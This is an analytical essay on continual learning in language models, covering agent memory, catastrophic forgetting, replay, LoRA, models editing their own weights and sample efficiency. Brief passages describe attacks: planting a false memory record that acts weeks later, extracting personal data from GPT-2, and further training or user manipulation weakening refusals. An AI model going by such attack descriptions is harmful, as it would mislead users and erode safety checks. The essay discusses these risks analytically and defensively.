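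Even a model that has the right information may not use it. In an experiment in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the latest value of a changed fact in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval hardly changed this. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls this kind of failure "state drift" and separates it from failures to find the fact. It is unclear how common state drift is. Two AI judges often disagreed about which failures counted, and human reviewers counted fewer than the first judge did.

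A change to one fact can also affect other stored facts. If a colleague moves to another office, a note about their commute is probably wrong, even if nobody has mentioned the commute. *MEME*, a benchmark of such dependencies, tested six memory systems. They retrieved unchanged facts adequately but averaged only 2.9% on one type of dependency question and 1.4% on another. An agent that kept files and used Claude Opus 4.7 closed only part of the gap, and it cost about 70 times as much as the baseline.

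Rewriting notes to keep them current introduces new errors. *Useful memories become faulty* describes an experiment in which GPT-5.4 solved abstract grid puzzles of six types. The model often merged lessons from different types into one when the software forced it to revise its notes after every puzzle. When it could choose when to revise them, it kept a separate set of examples for each type, but only after 568 puzzles. This bears on Patel's point about compression, because a written rule can be worse than the examples behind it if the model has grouped the wrong examples together.

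### How far better management helps

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents could learn through a well-managed memory while their weights stay the same. It attributes the failures to poor management, and some experiments support this. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents that repaired faulty code and stored lessons from each repair. The software checked each lesson by running tests and filed it under the type of problem it came from. When the agent retrieved lessons only from the matching type, its average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further comparisons with randomly ordered problems, this method beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no new learning. Problems in real work aren't labelled this neatly, so an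 agent would also need to recognise the type of each new one.

Training can teach models to use memory better. *SCLATE* trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with existing harnesses and memory systems. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose by 16.7 percentage points, while the number of file lines it read fell by a factor of 6.8. It also wrote more detailed memory records, and its accuracy on a benchmark it had not trained on rose by up to 11.8 points. Some of the gain may come from more practice at coding, and a four-billion-weight model has more room to improve than a frontier model.

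Under the working test, remembering facts between sessions is an engineering gap, since existing methods work fairly well and have been improving. Learning a whole job through long contexts and written notes is less clearly an engineering gap. Known methods help somewhat, but the experiments cover days of work at most, and better record-keeping doesn't by itself make a model act on what it retrieves.

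*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on stored information. It finds more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling its use, recovering from errors or discarding it. It calls validation, which checks information before it enters memory, "the missing gate", and rollback, which undoes the effects of a bad record, "the rarest capability".

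Suppose an agent wrongly records that a customer has agreed to monthly payments. It may then copy the error into a summary, schedule the payments and mention them to another agent. Deleting the original record would not undo any of this. An attacker could also plant a false record in one conversation that takes effect weeks later. Ding and colleagues don't claim to have covered the whole field, so their count shows what researchers have focused on, not what is impossible. Databases can already record where an entry came from and reverse a transaction, which suggests that some of the neglected work is ordinary engineering.

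### Does general intelligence need a hippocampus?

Park (2026) argues in *Position* that language models lack a specific kind of memory and that adding it is the key to AGI. Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, which covers facts and events that a person can consciously recall, from implicit memory, which covers habits and skills such as riding a bicycle. People can form an explicit memory after one experience but usually need repeated practice to form a habit.

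The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is central to explicit memory. In Park's account, one part of it represents each experience with a small set of active neurons, which keeps similar events distinct. Another part links the elements of an event, so that a single cue can bring back the rest. The word "summer", for example, may bring to mind a beach, the sound of the waves and the smell of the breeze. The hippocampus also helps turn temporary memories into lasting ones in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

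Park compares language models to implicit memory because training changes their weights gradually, in response to errors, and spreads what they learn over many weights. He argues that long-term planning, symbolic reasoning and awareness of one's own thinking require explicit memory. He says that even a model that correctly works out 17 × 6 in writing is more like someone moving beads on an abacus than someone who understands multiplication.

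The comparison fits the weights much better than the context window. A model that reads a client's name once can use it thousands of tokens later, without repetition or any change to its weights. Attention can also use a partial cue to find related information, much as the hippocampus does. Retrieval systems and notes extend this ability beyond one session. Language models with these additions already have some of what Park says they lack, though in a cruder form.

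Park's inference from the brain to machines is also open to question. Evidence that people use the hippocampus for planning doesn't show that every planner needs the same structure. Even among people, the link between the hippocampus and general intelligence is loose. In a 1997 study that Park cites, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi had been damaged early in life. They had learned to read and write and had acquired a fair amount of general knowledge at ordinary schools, but their memory for daily events was so poor that they couldn't be left alone. The study undermines the claim that intelligent thought requires a healthy hippocampus, but supports the more modest claim that someone without a functioning memory for events would struggle to hold a job.

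The brain is more useful here as a guide to what a memory system must do. Current systems struggle to keep similar events apart, as the merged puzzle lessons and contradictory records show. The biology also complicates Patel's argument that people have no division like the one between a model's weights and its activations. Park describes a fast store for new events and a slower one that gradually takes over some of their content. Retrieval and notes are a rough version of the fast store, but they don't transfer anything to a slow one, because the model's weights stay the same however often it reads its notes.

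## Can experience be written into the weights without erasing what is there?

Developers can change a model's weights by training it on new material, but this tends to destroy what the model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in a small network that lost its ability to add one to other numbers while learning to add two. Large language models still have the problem, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that larger models forget more.

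### Two tasks, two weights

Take a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. Training from zero changes both weights equally and ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Because the second input is zero, w₂ has no effect on the error, so training on task B changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The network now gets task B right, but its output on task A is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

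The network is big enough for both tasks, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve them. Training missed that solution because the examples for task B contained no information about task A. In a language model, each weight affects a vast number of predictions, so learning almost anything new disturbs some of what the model learned before.

A network can also lose its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training an image network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. In one run, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network would achieve. They measured accuracy on the task the network had just practised, so forgetting can't explain the decline. Some of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, and many weights had grown too large to adjust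 easily.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, tracks how much each unit contributes to the output. It occasionally gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least useful units, so the network always has some units that can still learn. Networks trained this way kept learning well through thousands of tasks. But the method isn't designed to preserve old knowledge, so a system that learned for years would also need a remedy for forgetting. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model.

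### Why the brain might need two stores

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed complementary learning systems theory to explain why the brain has both a fast and a slow memory store. To generalise, a network has to store what it learns in shared connections. To avoid overwriting old knowledge, it then has to learn in small steps, with old and new examples mixed together. But a person may need to remember an event after experiencing it once. In their theory, the hippocampus records the event immediately and replays it later, partly during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb it gradually among older memories.

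Transformer notes that the hippocampus keeps its memories largely separate, so a new one doesn't automatically overwrite the rest. Engineers have borrowed from the brain, with some methods mixing old material into the new and others confining new learning to a small part of the network.

### Replay and penalties

Replay is the simplest method. The developer keeps some of the old training data and mixes it into the new. In the two-weight example, alternating between the two tasks brings the weights to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1.

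Adam Ibrahim and colleagues tested replay on language models in 2024. They trained a model with ten billion weights on 300 billion tokens, then on 300 billion more from a different collection, with 5% old text mixed into the second stage. They also raised the learning rate again at the start of that stage, then gradually lowered it. The model did about as well as one trained from scratch on both collections, and the update took half as much computation as starting over. When they moved a smaller model from English to German, they used 25% old text. Transformer therefore overstates the computation needed when it says developers must retrain a model on everything it already knows plus the new material.

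Replay works at a useful scale, but Ibrahim and colleagues chose the data and when to train on it. An assistant that learned from one customer's complaints would have far less text and would need some way to select the parts worth learning.

Another family of methods limits changes to important weights. One of the best known, according to an IBM article on continual learning, is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017. After task A, the algorithm estimates how strongly each weight affects the network's answers. While learning task B, it minimises

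L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L_B is the error on task B, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A and Fᵢ is its estimated importance. A larger λ protects the old task more strongly. DeepMind's researchers used the method to train one network on ten Atari games in turn. It kept much of its skill at earlier games, but it scored less than ten separate networks would have.

In the two-weight example, both weights mattered equally in task A, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. With λ = 1 and half the squared error as L_B, the best compromise is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network then answers 3 instead of 2 on task A, and 2 instead of 3 on task B. It misses the solution that fits both tasks exactly because the penalty treats each weight separately, while task A depends only on their sum. A penalty that included every pair of weights would find that solution, but a model with a billion weights has about half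 a billion billion pairs.

### Confining the change

Developers can also freeze the existing weights and train a small number of new ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large frozen matrix. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 needs 2 × 16,384 × 16 = 524,288 new numbers, compared with 268 million in the original. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. But while the adapter is active, it changes the result of every calculation that uses the matrix, so the model can still forget. Transformer also describes LoRA as suitable for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

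Sparse memory fine-tuning confines the change much further. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tested it in 2025 on a model with 1.3 billion weights that included a memory layer with a million slots. The model reads only a few slots for each token. When new text arrives, the algorithm finds the slots that the model reads often for this text but seldom for ordinary text, and training changes only those. After the model had learned a set of new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, which lets every weight change, and by 71% with LoRA, though all three methods taught the new facts about equally well.

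This is the clearest evidence that forgetting depends heavily on where the changes are made, but it concerns short facts. A fact such as a new colleague's birthday fits naturally in slots that ordinary text seldom uses, whereas a better way of writing reports would have to influence most of what the model does.

### From the context window to the weights

If a model already performs better with certain notes in its context window, training can teach it to behave as though they were still there. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the notes c and a question x. Another copy, the student, sees only x. Training adjusts the student's weights w to minimise

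KL(p(y | c, x; w₀) ‖ p(y | x; w))

where w₀ are the original weights, y is the answer and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Researchers call this context distillation. The student learns from the teacher's probability for every possible token, which contains more information than the token the teacher happens to pick.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Self-Updatable Large Language Models by Integrating Context into Model Parameters* to help a model absorb small, frequent experiences without adding weights. They generate varied questions about the new material and train the student on them. Information that none of the questions covers may not carry over. In an earlier experiment on writing database queries, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that distilling examples from the context worked 9% better than training on the same examples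 directly.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. SEAL briefly trains the model on the self-edit using LoRA, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. An outer loop keeps the self-edits that improved the results and trains the model to write more like them (The Brighter Side of News, *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*). The model can also choose its learning rate and how long to train (MIT News).

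SEAL's main test used a model with seven billion weights. Without any update, the model answered about 33% of the questions correctly, and training on the passages barely helped. After two rounds of learning to write self-edits, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than when it trained on notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But when the model was updated on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages got worse, so SEAL doesn't prevent new training from erasing what the model already knows.

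Rewriting helps because training on a fact once, in one form of words, seldom makes the fact usable. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, treats learning from small, specialised collections of text as one of the main limits on current models. In an experiment first published in 2024, Yang and others took 265 books and articles, about 1.3 million tokens, and had a stronger model write 455 million tokens about the people, places and ideas in them. After training on this new text, a model with eight billion weights answered 56% of the exam questions without access to the originals, up from 39%. Training on the originals alone gave 38%. The improvement took about 350 times as much text as the originals contained.

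### Networks that learn while they read

In the methods so far, someone pauses the model to train it. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, instead contains a small memory network M whose weights change while the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key kₜ and a value vₜ, as attention does, and measures how badly the memory predicts the value from the key:

ℓₜ = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

It then updates the memory:

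Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓₜ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient ∇ℓₜ is large when the token is surprising, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The term ηSₜ₋₁ carries some of that change to the next tokens, because what follows a surprise is often important too. The number α sets how quickly old content fades. The rest of the network stays frozen.

Google tested versions with up to 760 million weights and reported that they could find planted information in inputs of more than two million tokens. These tests measured memory within one long input, not across months of separate sessions. The update method is closely related to recurrence. DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design, performs the same kind of update on a matrix instead of a memory network, without the carried-over surprise.

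*Learning Long Context at Inference* describes a related method, TTT-E2E, which trains part of an ordinary language model on the text it is reading. The paper reports that accuracy and the time needed to process each new token both held steady as the input grew to 128,000 tokens. However, full attention remained much better at finding one arbitrary detail in a long text, because it keeps every token instead of a compressed version of the text.

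Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to many speeds. Some parts of the network might update every few tokens and others every few thousand, while the deepest layers hardly change. The fast parts follow the current context, and the slow ones retain recurring patterns. IBM reports that Hope, a model Google built on this principle, predicted text better than a standard transformer and scored higher on common-sense reasoning tests. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said that the results don't resolve the problem of forgetting.

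The Hope models had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, and Google's benchmarks did not test whether they could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea was not new and probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Liu thinks human-level learning would require a system to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that the method would be enough for continual learning.

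### Models that edit weights by hand

In November 2026, two groups let a language model inspect a network's weights and change them with code it wrote, without training the network.

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it hit its token limit. Astra ran tests, traced the repetition to one direction in the internal numbers of layers 15 and 19, and adjusted 131,072 of the model's roughly 800 million weights. The Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) reports that the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, and that the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

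Astra had repaired a fault that kept the small model from finishing, but it probably hadn't taught the model any mathematics. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, which seldom repeats itself, produced no significant gain. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University suggests that Astra could do this only because it had been trained on earlier experiments in which people had done the same.

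In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B edit a copy of its own 27 billion weights. They gave the model its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics and a Python workspace that blocked training. In each session, it could run up to 20 batches of tests comparing the edited copy with the original on the same problems. When the model was ready to submit an edit, the software tested it once on 256 problems that the model could not see, and the model then submitted or withdrew it. The table shows the first eight sessions under these rules.

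| Session | Edit the model kept | Decision | Change in accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger time-step bias in 7 layers | Submitted | +0.5 points, not significant |
| 2 | One direction subtracted in the last layer | Submitted | +4.0 points |
| 3 and 4 | None | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Faster decay in one layer | Withdrew | Not tested |
| 6 | Slower decay in nine layers | Withdrew | Not tested |
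| 7 | None | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Slightly larger time-step bias in 48 layers | Submitted | +6.6 points |

The best edit raised the time-step bias, which affects how quickly memory fades in a linear-attention layer, in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. According to the model's own explanation, the edit kept long reasoning from getting stuck. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 percentage points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, which could account for the whole gain in accuracy. As in the MIT experiment, the model mostly became better at finishing its answers.

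Fan and colleagues started each of the eight sessions from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not accumulate. They emphasise that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, but three edits of different quality, made in random order, would form a rising series one time in six. The experiment doesn't show that a model can improve itself and then build on the improvement, which consolidation would require.

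The smaller models in the same family failed. The one with two billion weights made no edit, and most of its code didn't run. The four-billion model added random noise to its weights, got every test problem wrong and then withdrew its edits. The nine-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so it couldn't have seen that the edit broke problems it used to get right.

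Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but their evidence is weak because each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. When all four sizes had the same limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, the 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded in later sessions, where a lower limit of 4,096 tokens let it run more tests.

In a separate task, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the damaged copy solved nothing. The 27-billion-parameter model found the matrix and capped its extreme values, which brought accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. This is impressive debugging, but it restored part of an old ability rather than adding a new one. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article written by an automated newsroom, had found no independent replication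 of the preprint by 26 November.

### Forecasts and events

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that it would not be solved within a few years. Ilya Sutskever agreed on Patel's podcast some months later. Dario Amodei said that August that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The publication Transformer also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from solving it.

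By early December 2026, public evidence did not support Douglas's forecast. Researchers had shown that a model can absorb large batches of text with little forgetting, learn isolated facts with modest damage, adapt while reading a long input, and correct a specific fault in its own weights. No published experiment had shown one large model doing all of this over months of varied work. Douglas's phrase "in a satisfying way" is vague enough that he might disagree, and companies' unpublished work could be further ahead. Patel's forecast covers several years, so it is too early to judge.

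Deployed products had advanced less. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA, but each update is a separate training job. The closest product to a model that learns in use is probably the autocomplete model from Cursor, a coding company. In 2025, Cursor said it trains this model on which suggestions programmers accept and releases new versions several times a day. This resembles the daily updates of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, but for one narrow task with immediate feedback. No leading developer had announced a general assistant that writes each user's experience into its weights; ChatGPT, for instance, stores its memories as text.

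Some people doubt such an assistant is necessary. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects scaling existing systems to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it". Reece's experience with his coding assistant fits that prediction, but the best agents on Continual Learning Bench captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

By the working test, adding new text to a model's knowledge looks like an engineering gap, since replay, rewriting and sparse updates each close part of it. Learning a job from unsorted experience is harder to classify, because the known mechanisms cover parts of the task and nobody has measured whether combining them works better with scale.

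### Obstacles to deployment

Even a method that worked in the laboratory would raise problems that frozen weights avoid. If an assistant learned about one patient's illness and the update went into weights that everyone shares, another user might be able to extract the information by prompting the model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, telephone numbers and other personal details from GPT-2 this way in 2021. The patient might also ask the company to delete the information. The company could erase a note stored outside the weights in seconds, but to remove one person's influence from shared weights, it would have to return to an earlier version and repeat the later training without that person's data. Doing so without retraining is an unsolved research problem.

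Giving each user separate weights would prevent such leaks, but storing a full copy of the model for each user is infeasible. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so 100 million copies would need 81 exabytes. Rank-16 adapters on two large matrices in each of its 126 layers would take 264 megabytes per user, or about 26 petabytes for 100 million users, which a large company could store.

Personal adapters are harder to run than a single shared model. A server normally loads one set of weights and uses it for many users at once, but it has to fetch and apply each personal adapter separately. Engineers have built software that does this for thousands of adapters. The larger problem may be that training one user's adapter doesn't improve anyone else's. A human employee learns from one customer and serves the next one better. A company that wanted the same from its model would have to decide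 which lessons it could safely share between users.

Testing is the other difficulty. Developers spend weeks testing a model before release, but the results apply only to the weights they tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that if a model keeps learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that further training on harmless examples could weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. If a model learned from users' feedback, they could also manipulate it deliberately. A more ordinary problem, which Goodhart raises in the IBM article, is that businesses expect software that worked yesterday to work today.

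Fan and colleagues propose testing every edit, keeping a record so that people can undo it, and having a person approve each new version. Their check on 256 problems had a standard error of 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points, so it could easily miss a one-point loss, which would be disastrous if repeated over twenty versions. Comparing each version with the original as well as its predecessor would reveal the total decline, but only in abilities that the test covers. A company could afford to do this thoroughly for one shared model that changes once a day. With millions of personal versions, it would have to rely on quick automatic checks for nearly all of them.

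## Does the need for so much training data show that a learning principle is missing?

In Yang's experiment, adding knowledge from books and articles to a model's weights took hundreds of times as much text as the originals contained, whereas a student might read them once or twice. People appear to be far more sample-efficient than language models, meaning that they improve more per example or per hour of experience. Some critics conclude that the models lack a principle of learning that brains use.

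### How large is the gap?

Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference close to a millionfold, but 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

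This count leaves out what people see, hear and feel apart from language. Patel thinks including it would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that it could match or exceed a frontier model's training text. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how to discount the repetition in what people perceive. Patel and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, doubt that this data matters much, since people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as anyone else.

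Another common reply is that evolution did the pretraining for us. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Patel estimates that today's frontier models have about five trillion weights, which at two bytes each take up 10 terabytes, some 13,000 times as much as the genome. Evolution therefore can't have passed down anything like a trained network. It could have passed down a good learning procedure, along with drives such as curiosity that steer people toward useful experience. But critics say a better learning procedure is what's missing, so anyone who gives this reply accepts much of their case.

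Size may explain some of the gap. Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, or 30 times as many as Patel's estimate of a frontier model's weights. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues limits how much this can help. If a developer has divided a computing budget in the best way between N weights and D tokens, then αA/N^α = βB/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no A/N^α term, so it could reach the same loss with less text, D′:

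D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 8.5 with the published constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. Patel, who gives a factor of about ten, concludes that people must follow a different curve. However, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to much smaller models that read each text once, so it may not hold for an enormous network that goes over its experience repeatedly.

### Twenty hours of driving practice

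In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied on 22 November that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving despite "billions of hours of training data", while most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless taxis already carry paying customers (NDTV, 2026).

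The second objection only partly addresses LeCun's point. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could, in any conditions, but the taxis operate only in selected areas. They do show that systems built with current methods can learn to drive well, though not with as little practice as a person needs.

The first objection is stronger. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 17 million times the teenager's 20 hours. But a 16-year-old has also been awake for about 93,000 hours. Counting all of those hours cuts the ratio to about 3,500, in line with Patel's estimate that a gap of at least three or four orders of magnitude remains. The calculation is rough, because Tesla doesn't train on every mile and a teenager learns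 nothing about driving during much of that waking time.

A 2018 experiment shows how much prior knowledge can matter. Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster. The average time to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20.

Self-driving systems also have to run on a computer that fits in a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion four-bit weights, while the brain has more than 4,000 times as many synapses. The limit of seven- to ninefold doesn't apply to models this small, because it concerns models larger than the best size for their budget. Under the scaling law, there is no limit to how much extra data a model that is too small may need, and below a certain size no amount is enough.

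Byrnes offers a version of the argument that allows for prior experience. He says nobody can take a general learning algorithm, train it on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then give it 30 hours in a real car and get a human-level driver. He thinks if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

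The essay's author replied that a much larger version of an existing method, EfficientZero V2, might learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, and gave this a 60% chance. Two years is at most about 17,500 hours, less than a teenager's waking life. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. On a set of Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on average after the equivalent of two hours' play, though it did badly on some games that need long exploration. But the author agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing for learning to drive as people do. By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed mainly about how unfamiliar those ideas would be and how much computation they would need.

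### Practice that can be repeated

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes up for poor sample efficiency with repetition. Many copies of a model attempt the same problem from the same starting point, with hundreds to thousands of attempts per problem according to Dwarkesh Podcast.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must therefore be "grindable" as well as checkable by a program. A grindable task is one that a developer can reset and run many times in parallel. Andrej Karpathy had listed similar conditions the year before, in a post quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog (2025): the environment must be resettable, efficient and rewardable. Software problems meet these conditions, but building a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected does not, because the result may take years and nobody can replay the events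 with one decision changed.

Suppose new companies succeed 10% of the time, and a better way of choosing their first product would raise this to 12%. A researcher would need about 3,800 companies using each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A data centre could make that many attempts at a small coding problem in an afternoon, but with real companies, the market would have changed before the results came in. People learn from far fewer cases because they use more information than the final outcome, such as a customer's reasons for leaving.

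Learning from long tasks takes a lot of computation, even when developers can repeat the tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* discusses tasks that take people about an hour and a half and that OpenAI's o3 model completed half the time. If o3 wrote about a million tokens per attempt, which is the paper's guess, a pass-or-fail verdict would provide less than one bit of information per million tokens.

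Many skills are also too specific to one workplace to justify a training programme. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model for this textbook problem, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and she has many other small tasks of this kind. Patel argues that a human assistant is valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

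He also thinks AI companies reveal their own doubts by paying for so much specialised training, because teaching models to use spreadsheets and web browsers in advance would be pointless if they could soon learn on the job. This doesn't quite follow, since even a model that could learn to use a browser in a day would be cheaper to train once than to retrain for each of a million customers. Patel grants this for common tools, but says most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

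### Computer use as a test case

In June 2026, Patel found that AI systems were progressing much more slowly at operating a computer through its screen than at coding. Computer use should be easy to train, because a program can check whether an order was placed or a form submitted. Patel suggested that one reason for the slow progress was that Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, so developers would have to build copies of such sites, which took a lot of work. He expected rapid progress once AI systems could build good copies themselves.

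*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, introduced a benchmark that uses 31 such copies, including email, banking and team chat. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent files an expense claim by matching receipts to bank records, and a new email may change the task partway through. The agent can also ask a simulated user for missing information.

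A task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them, and that the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes.

| Model | Who ran or reported it | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
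| Claude Opus 5, lower run | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher run | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 72.6% |

The Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 results come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a table kept by a partner in the benchmark. It lists the two Opus 5 runs with the same effort and tool settings, so the 13-point difference between them must come from something else, perhaps the benchmark version. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* warns that the benchmark's two releases differ in tasks and grading, and that Anthropic changed both for its Fable 5.1 run. The Astra figure, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, covers only the offline part of the benchmark, which has 82 tasks according to *RSIAgent* (2026).

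Opus 5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 77.7%, it would have completed about one task in 900, but it completed 44%. It still earned about 60% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. In the June tests, agents could click, type and write code well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed instead of asking the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

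Even the lower-scoring Opus 5 run completed 50% more tasks than the best model in June. This fits Patel's prediction, although companies reveal too little about their training to show that copied websites caused the improvement. The improvement also suggests that slow progress in computer use was not due to a missing learning principle.

The work has also become cheaper. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempted task, or about $350 per completed task. According to Steel.dev, Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reports that its agent Sai completed 28% of tasks at $15.70 per attempted task, or about $56 per completed task.

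AI agents are still unreliable. In Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel recalled that Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. He was sceptical, and gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish. His caution has been justified so far, because most employers would not be satisfied with an agent that leaves more than half of its tasks unfinished.

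### Paying for training once

On the engineering view, developers don't need to close the data gap, because they can spread the cost of training over many uses. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one would not be worth training. But a model can do this once and use the result in billions of sessions. If training a skill costs $100 million and people use it a billion times, training adds ten cents to the cost of each use.

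The most important skill would then be learning quickly within a session. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that a language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use new software after reading its documentation once. Patel's comparison is about training, where models still need far more examples of a new skill than an educated person does. Both observations can be true, and the engineering view requires only that quick learning within a session extend to whole jobs.

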